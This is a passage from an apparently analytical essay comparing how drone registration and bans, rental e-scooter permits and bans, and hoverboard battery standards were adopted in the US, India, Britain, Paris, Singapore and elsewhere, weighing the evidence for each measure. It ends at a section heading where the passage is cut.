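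In October 2014, India's regulator barred civilians from flying drones. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let hobbyists keep flying but began requiring them to register in December 2015. The two countries' policies were more alike for businesses, because the FAA had kept most American businesses from using drones since 2007.

### The White House crash and the American register

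At about three in the morning on 26 January 2015, a Phantom, a small and popular drone made by the Chinese company DJI, crashed on the White House lawn. The man flying it, an off-duty employee of a federal intelligence agency, had been drinking nearby and lost control of it. He called the Secret Service later that day, and prosecutors brought no charges. The drone hurt nobody, but it had got past the White House's defences. President Obama responded that the country had no real system of rules for such machines and needed one. DJI released a software update to stop its drones from flying in central Washington.

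Registration came eleven months later, and officials gave other reasons for it. Pilots had reported 238 drone sightings in all of 2014 and more than 650 by early August 2015. Drones had also forced firefighting aircraft to turn back from wildfires in California. Many of the sightings were weak evidence. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' association with an interest in the result, reviewed 764 of the reports and found only 27 that explicitly described a near miss. Another reason was the coming Christmas season, when the FAA estimated that people would probably buy nearly 800,000 drones, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2015).

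The FAA was in a hurry, so it issued *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) without the usual public comment beforehand. The rule took effect on 21 December and covered drones weighing more than 250 grams (0.55 pounds) and less than 55 pounds. According to Kaplan Kirsch's *FAA Issues Interim Final Rule Establishing Registration Process for Small Unmanned Aircraft*, owners had to give their name, address and email, pay five dollars and read a summary of the operating guidelines. They then had to mark the drone with their registration number.

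The lower weight limit came from a task force made up largely of industry representatives, which worked backwards from the energy of a falling object. It took 80 joules as the energy at which a blow to the head has about a 30% chance of killing someone, and assumed that a small drone falls at no more than about 25 metres per second. The energy of a moving object is

E = ½ × m × v²

so a drone of 0.25 kg falling at 25 m/s carries about 78 joules, just under the limit. This is a good example of a precise threshold, although it addresses the danger to people on the ground, while most of the alarm in 2015 was about collisions with aircraft. A drone light enough to be fairly safe for someone underneath may still be a hazard to a helicopter.

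Registration targets anonymous, careless flying. The FAA argued that a registration number links an aircraft to the owner responsible for it, and hoped that people who could be traced would fly more carefully. Calandrillo, Oh and Webb (2020), in *Deadly Drones?*, object that the marks may be unreadable after a collision, that the FAA has no real means of enforcement and that anyone planning an attack will not register. They also find it odd that a thirteen-year-old who gets a drone for Christmas must register a home address when the country has no similar register for guns.

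Calandrillo and colleagues are right about attackers, but the man whose Phantom landed on the White House lawn was not an attacker. Careless hobbyists caused much of the trouble in 2015, and registration at least showed them the guidelines. Calandrillo and colleagues prefer geofencing, which is software that keeps a drone out of restricted airspace regardless of what its operator wants. It would probably have kept the Phantom off the lawn. But geofencing depends on manufacturers keeping it switched on, and in January 2025 DJI replaced most of its American no-fly zones with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

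### How a court removed the rule and Congress put it back

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, challenged the rule in court eight days after the FAA published it. His petition, *Taylor v FAA* (2015), relied on a 2012 law that barred the agency from making any new rule about model aircraft flown for fun. In May 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed with him and struck the rule down for hobbyists. The 2012 law was clear and only Congress could change it, so the judges did not need to decide whether registration made anyone safer.

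Congress restored registration that December in a clause of the annual defence bill, so hobbyists did not have to register for about seven months. In 2018 it repealed the 2012 protection and required recreational flyers to pass a short safety test. The exemption dated from a time when people who flew model aircraft usually built them, joined a club and learned from other members. It was much harder to defend once most owners bought their drones ready-made and belonged to no club.

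### Rules for commercial pilots, and a radio number plate

In 2007 the FAA declared that drones were aircraft and that nobody could fly one commercially without specific permission, which it rarely gave. From September 2014 it granted exemptions to individual companies, starting with film-makers. General rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, took effect in August 2016. Businesses such as farms therefore waited more than nine years for rules that an ordinary person could comply with.

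Most clauses of Part 107 address a specific way a drone could hurt someone. To prevent collisions with aircraft, pilots had to stay below 400 feet in most places, give way to crewed aircraft and get permission to fly near busy airports. They could not fly over bystanders, because a drone might fall on them. They had to pass a written test and keep the drone in sight, so that somebody was always watching for hazards. Part 107 also requires pilots to tell the FAA within ten days about any serious injury, any loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property.

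Calandrillo and colleagues think the line-of-sight rule cost the country a great deal, because a delivery drone is of little use if its pilot has to keep it in sight. The FAA could waive the rule for individual operators, but for long-distance delivery it worked much like a ban with exemptions. The agency relaxed other restrictions as it gained experience, and since 2021 pilots have been able to fly at night and, with some drones, over people without applying for a waiver.

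A registration number on a drone's body helps only if someone recovers the drone. The FAA addressed this weakness in January 2021 by adopting Remote ID, under which a drone broadcasts an identifying code by radio throughout the flight, along with the drone's position, height and speed and the location of the pilot's controls. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can pick up the signal, but only the authorities can match the code to a name. Owners of older drones can attach a small transmitter or fly at an approved club site, and drones under 250 grams flown for fun are exempt.

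A drone-racing retailer and its owner challenged the Remote ID rule as an unconstitutional search. The appeals court upheld the rule in 2022, and the FAA began to enforce it in March 2024. Remote ID makes a careless pilot much easier to find during the flight. Someone who builds a drone without the transmitter, or disables it, stays as anonymous as before.

### India's notice of October 2014

India's Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA) banned civil drones in a one-page document dated 7 October 2014. *Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)/Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) for Civil Applications* barred every non-government organisation and individual from launching a drone in Indian civil airspace "for any purpose whatsoever". The DGCA cited growing interest in civil drones, crowded airspace over Indian cities, uncertain technology, and risks to both safety and security. The International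 Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets standards for air travel, had not yet published any for drones.

The DGCA's notice mentions no accidents. The closest thing to a triggering incident was probably a publicity stunt in May 2014, when a Mumbai restaurant flew a pizza to a tower block by drone and released a film of it. The police asked the owner to explain. Retailers were also discussing drone deliveries, and The Hindu reported that the notice had disrupted those plans. No official document connects the pizza flight with the ban, so it is safer to say that the DGCA was responding to the prospect of many drones than to a particular incident.

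The DGCA promised to lift the prohibition once it had written regulations, so it was formally a moratorium, but with no end date. The notice also listed the bodies whose approval civil flights would require, including the defence authorities and the Ministry of Home Affairs. Some lawyers later read it as a demand for prior permission instead of a ban, though an ordinary owner would not have noticed the difference. In July 2015 the police warned that any member of the public who flew a drone would face strict legal action, which DeshGujarat's *Operation of unmanned aircraft systems prohibited* (2015) describes as a precaution before Independence Day.

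The ban lasted four years for several reasons. The DGCA wanted its rules to match international ones, which did not exist yet. It needed the agreement of security agencies that gained little from allowing drones and could expect to be blamed if one carried a bomb. It also had no suitable law to amend. The Ministry of Civil Aviation told parliament that the existing Aircraft Rules did not cover the use, sale or purchase of drones.

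Weak enforcement may have mattered as much. According to *India's attempts at regulating civilian UAVs* (2016), from the Indian think tank ORF, people kept importing drones and flying them all over the country. Wedding photographers and hobbyists who ignored the ban had little reason to campaign against it, while companies that obeyed the law stayed out of the market. This is an inference, but it would help explain why such a broad ban met so little organised resistance. The regulator published draft guidelines in April 2016 and final ones in August 2018.

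### From permits to open skies in India

The new requirements took effect on 1 December 2018. According to Conventus Law (2018), they aimed to regulate drones much like other civil aircraft. Most owners needed an identification number for the drone, and most operators also needed a permit. The most unusual rule, "no permission, no take-off", required the pilot to request each flight through a government website, and the drone's own software was supposed to keep it on the ground until the approval came through.

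The rule was precise and ingenious, but few drones on the market could do what it required, and the website was not fully working when the rules began, so many people who wanted to comply couldn't. In January 2020 the government invited owners to declare drones they held without the proper papers, in effect admitting that five years of prohibition and permits had not kept drones out of private hands.

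India replaced the system twice in 2021. The first set of rules, in March, drew complaints from the industry about paperwork. The second, in August, cut the forms from 25 to 5 and the types of fee from 72 to 4. They divided the country into coloured zones on an online map, and in the green zones most drones could fly up to 400 feet without permission. Hobbyists with drones of up to two kilograms no longer needed a pilot's licence.

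On 27 June 2021, attackers used drones to drop explosives on an Indian air force base in Jammu, and some nearby districts banned private drones in response. The national government still published its draft of the more liberal rules less than three weeks later and adopted them in August. Fear of such an attack had helped to justify the 2014 prohibition, but by 2021 the government wanted a drone industry and did not bring the prohibition back. The new rules kept registration. In a notice of August 2025, the DGCA (2025) gave owners suspected of making false declarations a month to respond or risk losing their registration.

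### Gatwick: a shutdown without a culprit

Britain had the most disruptive drone scare. On the evening of 19 December 2018, a security officer at Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport, reported seeing two drones. The airport closed its runway, and each time it prepared to reopen it, more reports came in. The runway stayed shut for most of the next 33 hours. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting about 140,000 passengers.

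Nobody has established what people saw. The police counted 129 separate sightings and judged the witnesses credible in 109 of them, including pilots and airport staff, but no verified photograph or video of the drone has appeared. Officers flew their own drones in the search, and these may have caused some of the later reports. A senior detective said on 23 December that there might never have been a drone. The police then blamed poor communication for the remark and stood by the sightings.

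The police had arrested a local couple two days earlier and released them without charge after about 36 hours. By then newspapers had published the couple's names and pictures, and the police later paid them £200,000 in compensation and costs. The force closed its investigation in September 2019, having spent around £790,000 without finding an operator. Traceability was extremely poor, since investigators could not link the incident to a person or, with certainty, to a drone.

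Britain nevertheless answered with narrow rules, most of which it had prepared before anyone reported a drone at Gatwick. Since July 2018 it had been illegal to fly a drone within one kilometre of an airport boundary or above 400 feet. Parliament had also approved compulsory registration and an online competency test, both due to start in November 2019. In March 2019 the government widened the no-fly zone to roughly five kilometres and added strips beyond the ends of the runways. Registration and the test came into force on schedule for drones of 250 grams or more. An Act of 2021 gave the police new powers to order an operator to land a drone and to search for drones.

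The wider zone keeps careless pilots further from landing aircraft, but it would not have stopped a deliberate intruder at Gatwick, who was already breaking the one-kilometre rule and committing the much more serious crime of endangering an aircraft. Ministers treated the shutdown as the work of a criminal rather than a fault in drones generally. That, and having a set of rules already prepared, made it easier for them to leave everyone else's drones alone.

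### America's restriction on foreign-made drones

The United States took its broadest measure against drones ten years after it began registering them. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Drones need FCC approval because they contain radios, and equipment on the list cannot get it, so no new foreign model could go on sale. Congress had asked for a security review aimed mainly at the Chinese companies DJI and Autel, but the FCC's order covers drones from all foreign countries, including allies.

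The determination that the FCC attached to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) lists the risks of spying, data theft, attacks on crowds at the World Cup and the Olympics, and manufacturers disabling drones through software updates. It also states an industrial aim, that drones and their main parts "must be produced in the United States". Accidents played no part in the official case, which does not mention pilots who fly too high or too close to an airport. Registration, Part 107 and Remote ID all try to change how people fly, and flying more carefully does not change where a drone was made.

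The restriction was less drastic for owners than for manufacturers. The FCC (2025) confirmed in a fact sheet that people could keep using drones they already had and that shops could keep selling previously approved models. But DJI makes most of the consumer drones used in the country, and the ban on new models will affect owners more each year as approved ones wear out or go out of production.

Officials began making exceptions within weeks. In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on a Pentagon list of cleared products, and drones made in the United States with at least 65% American parts by cost. The first exemption is close to a product standard. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026), drones on the Pentagon's list have had their hardware and supply chain checked, and experts have tested them by trying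 to hack them. From March the Pentagon also granted conditional approvals to some foreign products if the company promised to move production to the United States. By late July these included drones from Air6 Systems in Austria, Verity in Switzerland and ABZ Innovation in Hungary.

Toy drones also came off the import ban list in June. *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had found no security risk in "unsophisticated, low-risk toys" without the range, sensors or data storage of ordinary drones. Each exception made the measure look more like a licensing regime, but the permits depend on where and how a company makes its drones, and a firm that breaks its promise to move production loses its approval. In July the FCC (2026) announced a one-year extension of the exemptions for the Pentagon's list and for mostly American drones,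 which would have lapsed at the start of 2027.

On 17 July the commission proposed going further by ending imports and sales of models it had already approved from certain companies. The drone lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht counted nine of them in sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026), and stressed that people could still fly the drones they owned. Four days later the FCC (2026) proposed the same treatment for foreign drones it called "military-grade". A drone would qualify with any one of seven features, such as a thermal camera, a laser scanner for mapping, a docking station, equipment for spraying pesticides, or the ability to fly in formation for a light show.

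These features have military uses, as the commission explained, but farmers, surveyors and rescue teams use them every day. In *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*, Timm (2026), a professional drone pilot, calls thermal imaging one of the most effective tools for finding missing people. TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reports almost unanimous opposition among those who commented. People who answer a consultation are mostly those with something to lose, so the figure is a poor guide to wider public opinion. Skydio's refusal to fully endorse the plan is more telling, because it is DJI's main American competitor. Timm still described the measure as a proposal on 1 December 2026.

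DJI has challenged the original restriction in court, arguing in February 2026 that the FCC had exceeded its powers, skipped legally required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects property and fair process (DJI, 2026). In April the company was still urging the judges not to dismiss the case. A ruling on 14 August in its separate dispute with the Pentagon did not help its case against the FCC, because the FCC's list applies to all foreign-made drones and does not depend on the Pentagon's view of DJI (McNabb, 2026).

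India had made a similar choice in February 2022, six months after it eased its restrictions on flying drones. It banned imports of finished drones, except for defence, security and research, but let manufacturers import parts. The government wanted drones to be built in India.

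## Rental e-scooters: permits in San Francisco, a ban in Paris

Aviation authorities often couldn't tell who was flying a drone. Cities had less trouble finding out who was responsible for a rental e-scooter, because a few companies owned nearly all of them, tracked each one by satellite and rented it out through a phone app. But the scooters needed no docking stations, so customers could leave them anywhere, including across a pavement or in front of a wheelchair ramp. San Francisco and Paris both got them in 2018. San Francisco removed them for a few months and then gave permits to two companies. Paris spent five years tightening its rules before it ended rentals.

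### San Francisco makes the companies apply

Hundreds of scooters began appearing in San Francisco in March 2018, according to The Business Journal (2018). Fortune's *The New Battle Between Cities and Ride Sharing Apps* (2018) reports that Bird, one of the three companies involved, loudly publicised its arrival, although people often call the launch unannounced. The companies did not wait for the city to agree. Residents complained about people riding on pavements without helmets and leaving scooters in the way. On 16 April, City Attorney Dennis Herrera wrote to Bird, LimeBike (now Lime) and Spin, saying their operations were unlawful and a public nuisance.

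The letters gave the companies until 30 April to show how they would comply with the law, according to Smart Cities Dive (2018). Bird maintained that it did not have to stop immediately, and city crews kept impounding scooters in the meantime. Three days after sending the letters, Herrera (2018) wrote in the San Francisco Chronicle that the city was "not interested in banning an emerging industry".

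On 24 April the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted unanimously to require a permit for any company that parked rental scooters on public ground. The San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco announces next steps in regulating shared, powered scooters* (2018) sets out the terms. From 4 June the city would impound any rental scooter without a permit and fine its owner $100 a day, and a company that kept operating without a permit would become ineligible for one. Up to five companies could share 1,250 scooters for the first six months, and perhaps 2,500 after that. The city believed about as many were already on its streets, so the cap mainly stopped the fleet from growing.

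Permit applicants had to carry insurance, share trip data with the city, offer a plan for people on low incomes and explain how they would address riding and parking on pavements. California law already prohibited riding on the pavement and leaving a scooter where it blocked pedestrians. The permit system gave companies a reason to make their customers obey, because the city's transport agency, the SFMTA, could revoke their permits.

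Twelve companies applied, and the agency chose two small ones, Scoot and Skip. Its director, Reiskin (2018), explained in *Pilot Powered Scooter Share Permit Program* that the city had received thousands of complaints that spring and impounded more than 500 scooters. Staff rated the applications on safety, access for disabled people, service to poorer districts, public outreach, labour and the environment. They also considered each company's record of obeying city rules. Scoot and Skip offered riding classes, free helmets and staff who would correct bad riders in the street. Skip already had a prototype lock for securing scooters to fixed objects, and Scoot promised to try one.

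Each company could put out 625 scooters. Five permits would have meant 250 scooters per company, which several applicants said was too few to attract customers. Reiskin also expected five companies to crowd their scooters into the flat, busy centre.

None of the three companies that had launched in the spring won a permit. Lime planned to appeal, and its chief executive complained that the agency had picked "inexperienced scooter operators that plan to learn on the job", as KQED reported. Other applicants thought the agency had marked them down for the behaviour of parent companies such as Uber and Lyft, according to Streetsblog SF's *SFMTA issues permits for two scooter companies* (2018). Lime's complaint about experience was fair, since much of the rating depended on untested promises. But a city that relies on companies to control their customers has good reason to consider how those companies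 behaved before they needed its approval.

San Francisco had hoped to choose permit holders by the end of June but did not issue the permits until October. For more than four months, nobody could legally rent out scooters on the street. This de facto moratorium ended because the agency had already committed to a permit scheme and had staff working through the applications.

### Paris tries rules first

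Paris also started with very few controls. Mayor Anne Hidalgo later told the city council that the law had given Paris few powers when the scooters arrived. The city fined offenders, limited parking to marked areas and negotiated a code of good practice with the companies. In 2020 it held a competition and licensed only three companies, Lime, Dott and Tier, to run 5,000 scooters each. One reason was that city staff had found it hard to deal with so many operators, according to Vial's civil engineering master's thesis, *The case of Paris' shared e-scooter ban and its impact on mobility* (2025). The companies also had to cap speeds automatically at 20 km/h.

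In June 2021 a scooter carrying two people hit a woman walking beside the Seine, and she died of her injuries. Later that year the rental companies slowed their scooters to 10 km/h in hundreds of crowded areas. This rule was precise, and the companies could enforce it by satellite tracking, without police.

By then Paris licensed scooters in much the same way as San Francisco, but it had twelve times as many as San Francisco's first cap allowed, for a population two to three times as large. The three companies' contracts were due to expire on 31 August 2023. Hidalgo (2023), in *Communication relative à la votation du 2 avril 2023*, told the council that this timetable was an opportunity to put scooters back at the top of the agenda. She complained that the national government had given up its plans to legislate, and that "regulation" had become a word for people who did not want to decide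 anything. She did not mention the death of 2021. In Kingdon's terms, the expiry of the contracts opened the policy window after years of complaints, and no single accident was needed.

### What a turnout of 7.5% shows

On 2 April 2023, Parisians voted for or against self-service scooters in their city. Of 1,382,322 registered voters, 103,084 took part, casting 91,385 votes against the scooters, or 89%, and 11,256 in favour, according to the results announced for the commission that supervised the vote (Charpenel, *Proclamation des résultats*, 2023). The vote was consultative, but Hidalgo had promised to follow it. The city let the contracts run out, and the ban took effect on 1 September (DW, *Paris bids rental e-scooters 'adieu'*, 2023).

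Privately owned scooters stayed legal, according to European Consumer Centre Germany's *Bike and e-scooter hire in Paris*. Owners could still ride them on the same streets at the same speed. Paris's ban on the rental business was sweeping because it removed careful customers along with careless ones.

The votes against the scooters came from 6.6% of registered voters. People had to turn out on a Sunday for a single question, and those who had tripped over scooters had more reason to do so than those who never thought about them, so the result does not reliably show what Parisians as a whole wanted. The city offered no online or proxy voting and opened few polling places, as Sylvain Maillard, a member of the National Assembly for Paris, complained in Travel Tomorrow. France's transport minister, Clément Beaune, called the vote "a massive democratic flop".

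Many scooter riders had no vote. In a 2019 survey of riders in Paris, Lyon and Marseille, which Vial summarises, 33% were foreign tourists and another 9% were French visitors. More than half of those surveyed were under 35.

The vote can't show that most Parisians wanted rentals to end, but it is also poor evidence that most wanted to keep them. The companies reported more than 16 million trips in 2022, yet fewer than 12,000 people voted to keep the service. Residents who rode the scooters evidently found them convenient, but few cared enough to spend part of a Sunday voting for them, which helped make the ban politically easy.

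The form of the question matters as much as the turnout, because a voter who would have accepted 5,000 scooters with fixed parking bays could choose only between keeping the service and abolishing it. In the same speech, Hidalgo said that a proposed code of conduct for street users could not be settled by a yes or a no and needed very precise content, which could also have been said of scooters.

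### The city's case and the companies' reply

Paris objected that rental scooters blocked pavements, frightened pedestrians, wore out quickly and mostly replaced walking or the metro. According to DW, the city recorded 459 accidents involving e-scooters or similar vehicles in 2022, three of them fatal, but those figures don't separate rented scooters from private ones. Enforcement also took up staff. Paris assigned municipal police to scooter checks, and San Francisco had to send crews to collect badly parked scooters.

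After the ban, the city's shared-mobility manager, Natalia Ciciarello, told Carey (2024), in *How the e-scooter ban has changed mobility in Paris*, that "statistically, there were not many accidents", but that many residents had reported "a feeling of insecurity". She also asked why a city should give so much space to scooters when people could make the same trip by bicycle and get some exercise, a judgement similar to the one Graubünden's voters had made about cars.

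The companies answered mainly with safety figures. Lime cited a survey in which 26% of scooter users reported a safety incident, against 51% of riders on Vélib', the city's shared bicycles. That comparison depends on how often each group rode, since daily riders have more chances to crash. A 2022 Lime paper that Vial cites offers a stronger comparison, with 5.36 deaths per 100 million scooter trips and 5.48 per 100 million bicycle trips. It also reported 36 incidents per million kilometres on streets without cycling infrastructure and 11 on other streets. If those incident rates are right, adding cycle lanes might prevent more injuries than a ban.

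However, companies learn of minor injuries only if customers report them. In *The Effect of Nighttime Rental Restrictions on E-Scooter Injuries*, Anderson, Rupp and colleagues (2021) found 296 patients with definite scooter injuries in the records of one large Atlanta hospital between February 2019 and August 2020. Over the same period, the rental companies received 237 injury reports for the whole city. Lime's claimed incident rate of 0.01% of Paris trips is therefore probably too low.

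Lime also said that 19% of scooter trips in Paris had replaced a trip by motor vehicle. Vial reports that independent interviews with 459 Paris riders produced a similar figure of 16%. In those interviews, 35% had switched from walking and 37% from public transport, so the city was right that most scooter trips did not replace a car trip.

### What replaced the rentals in Paris

Vial measured the ban's effect using counts from thermal cameras that can tell scooters from bicycles. After allowing for the season, scooter traffic fell by 21% at one point in central Paris and by 14% at another. A second analysis covered four points month by month and used the following year to estimate the normal seasonal change. It showed a fall of about 47% from September to November, though the change at the least central point was not statistically significant. Many riders evidently already owned scooters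 or bought them, so banning rentals took only some scooters off the streets.

Vial's evidence is much better on scooters than on what replaced them. Bicycle traffic rose by about 14% at one of the two central points and hardly changed at the other. Car traffic rose in the first analysis and fell in the second, where the overall change could easily have been due to chance. Three of the four cameras in the monthly comparison were on the Rue de Rivoli, which is closed to most private cars, and the 2024 Olympics disrupted traffic in the comparison year.

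Trips on dockless rental bicycles rose from about 750,000 in September 2022 to nearly two million in September 2023, according to Electrek's *After Paris banned electric scooters something surprising happened in the city* (2023). Former scooter customers probably account for part of the increase, but cycling was already growing fast in Paris. Ciciarello said in March 2024 that the city had not studied the effects of the ban. Neither the camera counts nor the bicycle figures show whether fewer people were hurt.

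Other governments ended scooter rentals after Paris did. *Unveiling the Surge* notes that Malta set its own ban for 1 March 2024. Melbourne's council voted in August 2024 to end its contracts with Lime and Neuron after complaints about safety and scooters on pavements. Madrid withdrew its operators' licences that autumn because they had not met its conditions, especially those on parking. Prague ended scooter rentals at the start of 2026. Melbourne and Madrid, much like Paris, had allowed only a few chosen companies to operate, so limiting the number of operators was not enough to save the service. Madrid's decision was the closest to ordinary licence enforcement, but it had the effect of a ban because it removed every licensed company at once.

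### Singapore closes the footpaths

In November 2019, Singapore restricted where people could ride e-scooters, whether rented or privately owned, which was nearly the opposite of Paris's approach. Riders were already barred from the roads, so most used footpaths. The government had first tried a narrower rule, cutting the footpath speed limit from 15 to 10 km/h that February (Khaw 2019, *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*). By the end of September, officers had caught 55 riders for speeding, and there had been about 90 reported accidents.

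An elderly cyclist died after a collision with an e-scooter in September. BSS reports that the death, along with fires that people blamed on charging, led to calls for a ban. *E-Scooters to Be Prohibited on All Footpaths Following Safety Review* (2019), from Singapore's Land Transport Authority, reports that offences and incidents had kept rising despite education, enforcement and new rules. The authority announced the footpath ban on 4 November. It took effect the next day, with warnings until the end of the year. From January 2020, a rider on a footpath risked a fine of up to S$2,000 and three months in prison. The authority also rejected every pending application to run a scooter-sharing service.

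Singapore's ban barred e-scooter riders from 5,500 km of footpaths and left them 440 km of cycling paths, according to ITS International's *Singapore bans e-scooters from pavements* (2019). It closed more than nine-tenths of their network at once. Scooters stayed legal and the rule was precise about where they could go, but in practice it resembled a rule against flying a drone within a kilometre of any building, because even a careful rider could not legally ride away from a home that was not on a cycling path.

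About 7,000 food-delivery riders depended on the scooters for work, according to NTU's *The Big Read* (2019), and hundreds went to confront their members of parliament. The government offered grants to help riders switch vehicles. Lam (2020), in *Oral Reply by Senior Minister of State for Transport*, told parliament in January that 3,550 eligible riders had applied by the end of 2019, but only a fifth had switched by then. Although the ban was quick to announce, the government still had to pay for enforcement and cycling paths. Lam said that the number of enforcement officers had grown from about 100 to 182 and that completing the cycling network might cost more than S$1 billion.

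Lam said that scooter accidents on public paths had fallen by about 30% since the ban. That figure covers only about two months, and without a count of rides it doesn't show whether riding became safer. If people rode half as much, a 30% fall in accidents would mean that the average ride had become more dangerous.

### Measuring the effects on traffic and injuries

Atlanta provides the best-known estimate of what a scooter ban does to car traffic. On 9 August 2019 the city banned scooter and e-bike rentals between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., and the companies switched the machines off remotely, so almost nobody could break the rule. Researchers used 47,477 records of average car travel times from Uber, covering 45 days before the ban and 45 days after it. They compared the affected area with similar areas nearby:

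effect = (zone after − zone before) − (comparison area after − comparison area before)

The second bracket removes changes that affected both places, such as the end of the summer holidays. Evening journeys in the centre took 0.24 minutes per mile longer than they otherwise would have, an increase of about 10%. The increase around railway stations was nearly the same. After football matches at the city's main stadium, journeys took about 37% longer, which added almost 12 minutes to a 13-mile drive home.

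The researchers concluded that many riders had gone back to cars, but they did not observe this directly. A city survey supports their explanation: 42% of scooter users said they would otherwise have taken a car or a ride-hailing service. The size of the effect is harder to accept, because Atlanta's scooters and e-bikes made a little over four million trips a year, or about 11,000 a day, and only some of those were at night. Uber's evening figures also start at 7 p.m., two hours before the nightly ban. The study is good evidence that a ban can add to car traffic, but weaker evidence that it would add as much as 10% elsewhere.

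The safety benefit of the same ban is uncertain. At the Atlanta hospital that Anderson and colleagues studied, the share of injured riders who arrived during the banned hours fell from 32% to 22%. With so few patients, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six.

Helsinki's narrower rules had clearer results. In September 2021 the city and the rental companies cut the daytime speed limit from 25 to 20 km/h and the limit after midnight to 15 km/h, and stopped rentals after midnight on Fridays and Saturdays. *Speed and Nighttime Usage Restrictions* (Pakarinen, Kobylin and colleagues, 2023) compared injuries at the city's three public trauma hospitals before and after these changes. Stockholm capped its rental fleet in January 2022, and Sweden banned riding and parking on walkways that September. *Alcohol and electric scooter injuries in an emergency department*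 gives injury figures for one Stockholm hospital and the number of rental trips in the city.

| City and period | Rental trips | Scooter injuries | Injuries per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, January–August 2021 | 2.85 million | 528 | 19 |
| Helsinki, January–August 2022 | 3.41 million | 318 | 9 |
| Stockholm, April–September 2021 | 8.9 million | 211 | 2.4 |
| Stockholm, April–September 2022 | 5.8 million | 138 | 2.4 |
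| Stockholm, April–September 2023 | 4.0 million | 121 | 3.0 |

The two cities' rates are not comparable because the Stockholm figures come from a single emergency department, so the changes within each city are more useful. In Helsinki, people took more trips and fewer of them got hurt. Trips were shorter in 2022, but injuries per kilometre still fell by 40%. Riders may have become more skilled, or the scooters safer, although the Helsinki doctors point out that the injury rate in Tampere, another Finnish city, barely changed when that city lowered only its night-time limit. In Stockholm, injuries and trips both fell by about 35% in 2022, so the cap seems to have reduced injuries by reducing riding, not by making each trip safer.

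A city's streets also affect how much danger scooters add. Cloud, Heß and Kasinger (2022), in *Do shared e-scooter services cause traffic accidents?*, studied 93 cities in six European countries, using the same kind of comparison as the Atlanta researchers. Police-reported accidents with injuries rose by an average of 8.2% after rental scooters arrived. They counted accidents of every kind, so the estimate allows for car or bicycle crashes that scooters may have prevented. The increase was 11.5% in cities with few separate bike lanes, but they detected no increase in cities with many. France was not among the six countries, but Paris ended scooter rentals while it was building the kind of streets where they seem to do the least harm. By 2024 it had more than 1,000 km of cycle paths and marked routes, up from 200 km in 2001.

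## Battery fires in hoverboards and e-bikes: product standards and transport bans

Scooter battery fires often start while the vehicle is parked indoors, so the cycle lanes and speed limits that can make riding safer don't prevent them. Rental companies charge their own scooters, but private owners mostly charge theirs at home. Engineers understood how the batteries ignite, so a rule could name the parts and faults responsible.

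### How one faulty cell sets fire to the rest

In a lithium-ion cell, lithium ions move between two electrodes, usually through a flammable liquid. A porous film thinner than a human hair keeps the electrodes apart. According to UL (2016), an American organisation that writes safety standards and tests products against them, a cell's safety depends chiefly on its design and on how well the factory keeps out contaminants.

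If a stray metal particle, a hard knock or overcharging breaks down the film, current flows directly from one electrode to the other and the cell heats up. Above a certain temperature, its materials react and release more heat, which speeds up the reactions. Engineers call this thermal runaway. An e-bike's battery pack holds dozens of cells side by side, so one burning cell can heat its neighbours until they ignite too. Manufacturers can prevent most such failures in a new battery by using uncontaminated cells, electronics that cut off the current in time, and a charger that matches the pack.

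### Hoverboards and UL 2272

Hoverboards, self-balancing boards with a wheel at each end, were among the most popular American Christmas presents of 2015. By mid-December the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for most household products, had heard of at least 16 fires in 12 states. By 17 February 2016 it had reports of 52 fires in 24 states since the start of December. Those fires had caused more than $2 million in damage and destroyed two homes.

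Businesses and institutions reacted before the CPSC did. More than 60 airlines refused to carry hoverboards, even as checked baggage. More than 20 American colleges banned them wholly or partly, and New York's transit authority banned them from its trains and buses. Amazon, Target and Overstock stopped selling them. Safety marks gave buyers little help, because some were counterfeit and others covered only one component, such as the charger.

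UL responded with a product standard, UL 2272, that covers the whole electrical system. Good cells can still overheat if the charger or control electronics don't suit them, so testers use complete boards. In the overcharge test, they introduce a fault into the protective circuit and keep charging, and the board passes only if the battery doesn't rupture, burn or explode. In other tests, they short-circuit the battery, drain it too far and charge its cells unevenly. They also shake and crush the board, splash it, partly immerse it, and drop it three times from about a metre onto concrete.

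UL 2272 was a precise rule. According to Product Law Perspective, it isn't meant to prevent falls, although falls and collisions accounted for most of the early injury reports.

The standard was voluntary, but the CPSC found a way to enforce it. On 18 February 2016 Howell, its acting head of compliance, wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers that his staff considered boards that did not meet the standard "to be defective", and that the agency might seize them at the border or seek a recall (Howell, 2016). He also reminded companies that they must tell the CPSC immediately about defects that could create a substantial hazard.

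ABC7 Chicago's *CPSC* (2016) reported the next day that no hoverboard on sale met the standard. Howell's letter therefore worked much like a ban on sales at first. Unlike India's notice on drones, it told manufacturers exactly what they had to do, and UL certified the first board that May. CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016), dated 6 July, announced the recall of about 501,000 boards after at least 99 reports of batteries overheating, smoking, burning or exploding. Owners got a refund, repair or replacement, depending on the model. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba agreed to demand test certificates from sellers on its sites.

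UL had a commercial interest in a rule that required its kind of testing, but the tests did address how hoverboards caught fire. In November 2016, UL extended UL 2272 to other personal electric vehicles. Two years after Howell's letter, the CPSC was still pressing companies to follow the voluntary standard (Kaye, 2018). When e-scooter fires became a serious problem in New York, the city had a tested standard to use.

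### The ban that New York's housing authority dropped

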